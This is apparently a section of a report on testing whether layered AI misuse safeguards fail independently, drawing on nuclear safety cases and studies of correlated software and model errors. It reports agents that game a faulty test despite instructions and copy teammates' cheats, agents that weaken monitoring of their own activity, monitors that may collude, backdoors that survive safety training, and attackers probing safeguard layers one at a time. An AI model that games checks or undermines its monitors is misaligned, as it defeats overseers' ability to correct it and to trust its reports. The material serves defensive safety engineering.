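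OpenAI also estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy with no safeguard other than the model's own training. The remaining 5 or so in 10,000 are a share of all outputs in typical conversations, few of which are likely to involve a user seeking abusive material. The check requires the share of harmful attempts that succeed, which could be far higher.

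Even a good test of this kind gives only an estimate for the conditions tested. In 2024 the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They suggested getting confidence from the surrounding design instead, for instance by having simple conventional equipment limit what the AI can do. Such limits are easier to set for a controller with a few permitted outputs than for a chatbot that can write almost anything.

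### Recording the result in a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and the check contributes to each. In the misuse example, the objective is an average of at most 2 successes in 10,000 attempts. The argument is the table of results with each safeguard and each shared support removed. The evidence is tests of the individual safeguards, preferably with the others switched off, and reasons to think that their misses are independent. The scope is the list of users, platforms and kinds of attack that the developer considered, similar to a reactor's design basis.

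*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a six-step framework modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The first step is to define all the AI systems and supporting infrastructure that the developer wants to deploy. The check depends on a broad enough definition. If it includes the model and the classifier but leaves out the file they both read, the analyst will never examine what happens when the file fails.

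In the example, the record would have to show a failed check. The developer might still argue for release because staff would quickly notice and repair a lost safeguard, similar to how a nuclear plant uses an allowed outage time. If the 10,000 attempts arrive evenly over the year, one safeguard could be out for about 11 days before the yearly average exceeded 2. The safety case would then need evidence that staff can detect a silent failure within that time. The developer would also have to justify assuming that attempts arrive evenly, since people who noticed the gap would have reason to make their attempts before it was repaired.

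The timing of the check also matters. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy, when the developer argues that tests have found no serious problem. In established safety engineering, developers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of use, basing it on a continuing assessment of hazards. Otherwise the case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. A developer that ran the check early could still separate two safeguards that shared a component. After launch, it would have to repeat the check whenever it changed a classifier, exempted another group of customers or moved the model to a new platform. Anthropic accepts part of this in its companion report on the Claude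 Opus 4 safeguards, where it notes that their effectiveness may change and commits to monitoring whether they remain sufficient.

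## Testing whether AI safeguards fail independently

The misuse example multiplied the safeguards' miss rates, which is valid only if they miss attempts independently. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai show how much this assumption matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If a developer has ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and harm follows only if all ten fail, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, when the failures are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Even if only a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause shared by all ten, the beta-factor model gives a probability of about 0.01, a hundred million times the independent figure.

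### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for making a model itself safe. They leave out monitoring and other controls around the model, which a developer might also use.

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **RLAIF** uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
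- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, then trains the AIs on the results.

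For each technique, they ask which of seven conditions, or failure modes, would give it a real chance of failing. Developers may be unwilling to pay the technique's cost. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or AIs may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave in general ("emergent misalignment"). Judging a task may be no easier than doing it. A model may also draw dangerous lessons from its safety training.

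| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
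| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique has the failure mode. An asterisk marks the three cells where the answer is "yes" according to the paper's text but not its table.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to adopt, and they share five of the seven failure modes. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and they need a supervisor who can recognise good work. Combining them therefore gives a developer much less protection than three independent layers would.

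Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only failure mode they share is generalisation. According to the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI share none, but nobody yet knows whether Scientist AI can be combined with the usual way of training models.

The disagreements affect some of the paper's conclusions. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which undermines the claim that it has among the fewest. The discussion also describes representation engineering as moderately costly and omits its generalisation problem, contradicting both the table and the detailed analysis. These problems don't change the result for the three easy techniques.

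Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The entries are judgements and don't measure how often two techniques fail together. However, they cite some direct evidence from an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and training against attacks could together fail to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

### Separately written programs

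Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

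Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Programs that share a weakness therefore do not always fail together, which is a reason to be careful with counts of common failure modes.

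Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This alone can make the misuse calculation wrong. Suppose half of the harmful attempts are easy to catch and no safeguard misses them, while each safeguard independently misses 10% of the other half. Each safeguard still misses 5% overall. But 5 attempts in 10,000 now get past all three, four times the 1.25 in the original example, so the developer no longer meets the target of 2.

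Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

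Redundancy still reduced failures by about two-thirds. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. If failures at these rates had been independent, an average group of three would have failed only about 0.3 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, that share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so two classifiers built from one model with different instructions would probably not fail very independently.

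### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI developers often use one language model to check another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, whereas random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

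Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a standard way of correcting for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so the measure of agreement must be corrected for chance. After the correction, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers' own version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

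Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike.

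Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Differences in tasks and measures may explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that were both wrong gave the same answer, while the code study measured whether programs failed the same tests. The code measure suits the safeguard check better, because a classifier has only one way to miss a harmful request. All three studies used models that are now old, and none tested safeguards against misuse. The studies give good reason to doubt that safeguards built from different models are independent, but they can't supply the miss rates for a particular system.

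### Cheating that spreads between agents

Safeguards can also start out independent and become linked in use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

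Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If two agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second agent instead cheated 94% of the time after seeing the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time, roughly 13 times as often.

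In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too. A test of the reviewer alone would have given it an almost perfect score and missed the later cheating.

The effect varied by model and setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, yet none cheated on the next problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work. Still, the results are a strong reason for developers to test agents together before counting each one as a separate safeguard.

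### People look for the weak point

Pumps fail by chance, but a person who wants help with a weapon will search for a request that gets through. Suppose three layers each independently block 95% of requests. Getting past all three at once by luck takes 8,000 tries on average. But if the person can tell which layer blocked a request, and can keep whatever worked against the previous layer, each layer takes about 20 tries, for a total of about 60.

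This is a serious problem for multiplying miss rates, and one reason Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity as a model. It matters less for the single failure check, because the analyst already looks for the worst failure at the worst moment. An AI developer can do the same, then measure how well the remaining layers stop people who know how they work.

Diversity helps if the layers examine different things. A disguised request may get past a filter on the user's input, but a filter on the output may still detect the dangerous answer, and the account's history may show a long series of attempts. The developer can also give the same refusal message whichever layer acts, and close accounts before they reach 60 attempts.

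### A model can act on its own safeguards

A reactor accident can damage safety equipment, but an AI agent with access to a company's computers might undermine the safeguards on it in pursuit of a goal. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity.

The nuclear procedure partly accounts for safeguards that fail together, because the analyst removes any equipment that the initiating event damages before applying the single failure. If the event is a misbehaving agent, the analyst should first remove every safeguard that the agent can switch off or edit, along with the agent's safety training, which has already failed. A monitor built from the same model may also be unreliable, because it may share the fault or collude with the agent. The design passes only if the remaining safeguards can tolerate one more failure.

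People are an obvious choice for one of the remaining checks because their errors have different causes from an AI's. Radpour gives an example from laboratory safety in which a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If not, both could miss anywhere from 0 to 20%. Radpour expects little overlap but warns that the most dangerous errors occur when people accept a wrong AI output without question. Human reviewers are therefore a better check if they record their decision before seeing the AI's.

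### Failure rates are uncertain and keep changing

The rule of thumb that a pump fails 1 time in 100 is useful because many similar pumps have run for years. AI developers replace their models much more often, and a new one can behave very differently. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the first version did not refuse requests that earlier models had refused.

Very low rates are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that at most 2 attempts in 10,000 succeed, a developer needs about 15,000 representative attempts with no successes. Showing a rate of at most one in ten billion would take about 30 billion attempts. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that has to be this reliable.

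Testing layers in pairs is much more practical than measuring the failure rate of the whole system. If two layers each miss 5% of attempts independently, both should miss the same attempt about 5 times in 2,000 tests. If they both miss the same 20 attempts, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the developer has found a dependency. The developer can repeat a test of this size for each new model. Some dependencies can be found without statistics, such as two layers that read the same file.

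### There is no agreed specification

The nuclear check starts from a design basis, and advanced AI may not have one. Byrnes (2026) raises this objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, drawing on his time as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built parts for missiles and a solar probe, though he doesn't claim to be an expert in their methods. Those engineers knew exactly what a part had to do and under what conditions, including any adversaries, and they understood the part well enough to predict test results in detail.

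He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run a company as well as the best human founders. Nobody could fully specify what such an AI should do, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. He thinks listing what it must not do doesn't solve the problem. A capable AI would find loopholes in the wording of a long list, and if it reliably followed the spirit of the list, "don't do bad things" would be enough.

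Byrnes still thinks this kind of engineering will be essential for AI developers, because AGI would have to behave well the first time it had a chance to take power, just as the probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. The specification would probably concern the AI's motives instead of its actions, but he says he doesn't know how to write or test one.

One commenter on the essay suggests aiming for high reliability on narrower tasks. Byrnes answers that a car tested only on a dry indoor track may fail at high speed in the rain. That is a good answer for AGI, but less so for a hosted chatbot that must not help with biological weapons, because the developer can name the harm, list the ways users reach the model, and keep testing under the conditions of actual use. Another commenter points to later safety methods by Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 1986 experiment.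 Engineers using these methods specify the unwanted outcomes and the states that could lead to them, which requires much less than a full account of what the AI should do.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first ask for attempt-by-attempt results from every safeguard on the same set of attempts, because average miss rates don't show whether two safeguards miss the same ones. The most useful number is the share of attempts missed by one layer that the next layer also misses. In the misuse example, the first layer misses 500 of 10,000 attempts, and the result depends on how many of those 500 the other two layers catch.

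| Share that each later layer misses of what reaches it | Average successes in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.25 |
| 6.3% | 2 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 100% (perfectly correlated) | 500 |

The safety case has little room for error. With a target of 2, it fails once the later layers miss more than about 6.3% of what reaches them, even if each layer still misses only 5% of all attempts. The reviewer should also ask for separate figures for the hardest attempts, because Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs.

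The developer should explain how it looked for anything the safeguards share, such as a base model or access rights. Skilled attackers who know the design should test each layer alone, each pair, and the complete system. If agents share messages or records in actual use, they should share them in the tests too. The developer should state which model version each result applies to.

Without this evidence, a cautious reviewer would assume that the layers fail together. The reviewer would then credit the developer with only the best single safeguard, which in this example lets through 500 attempts instead of 1.25.
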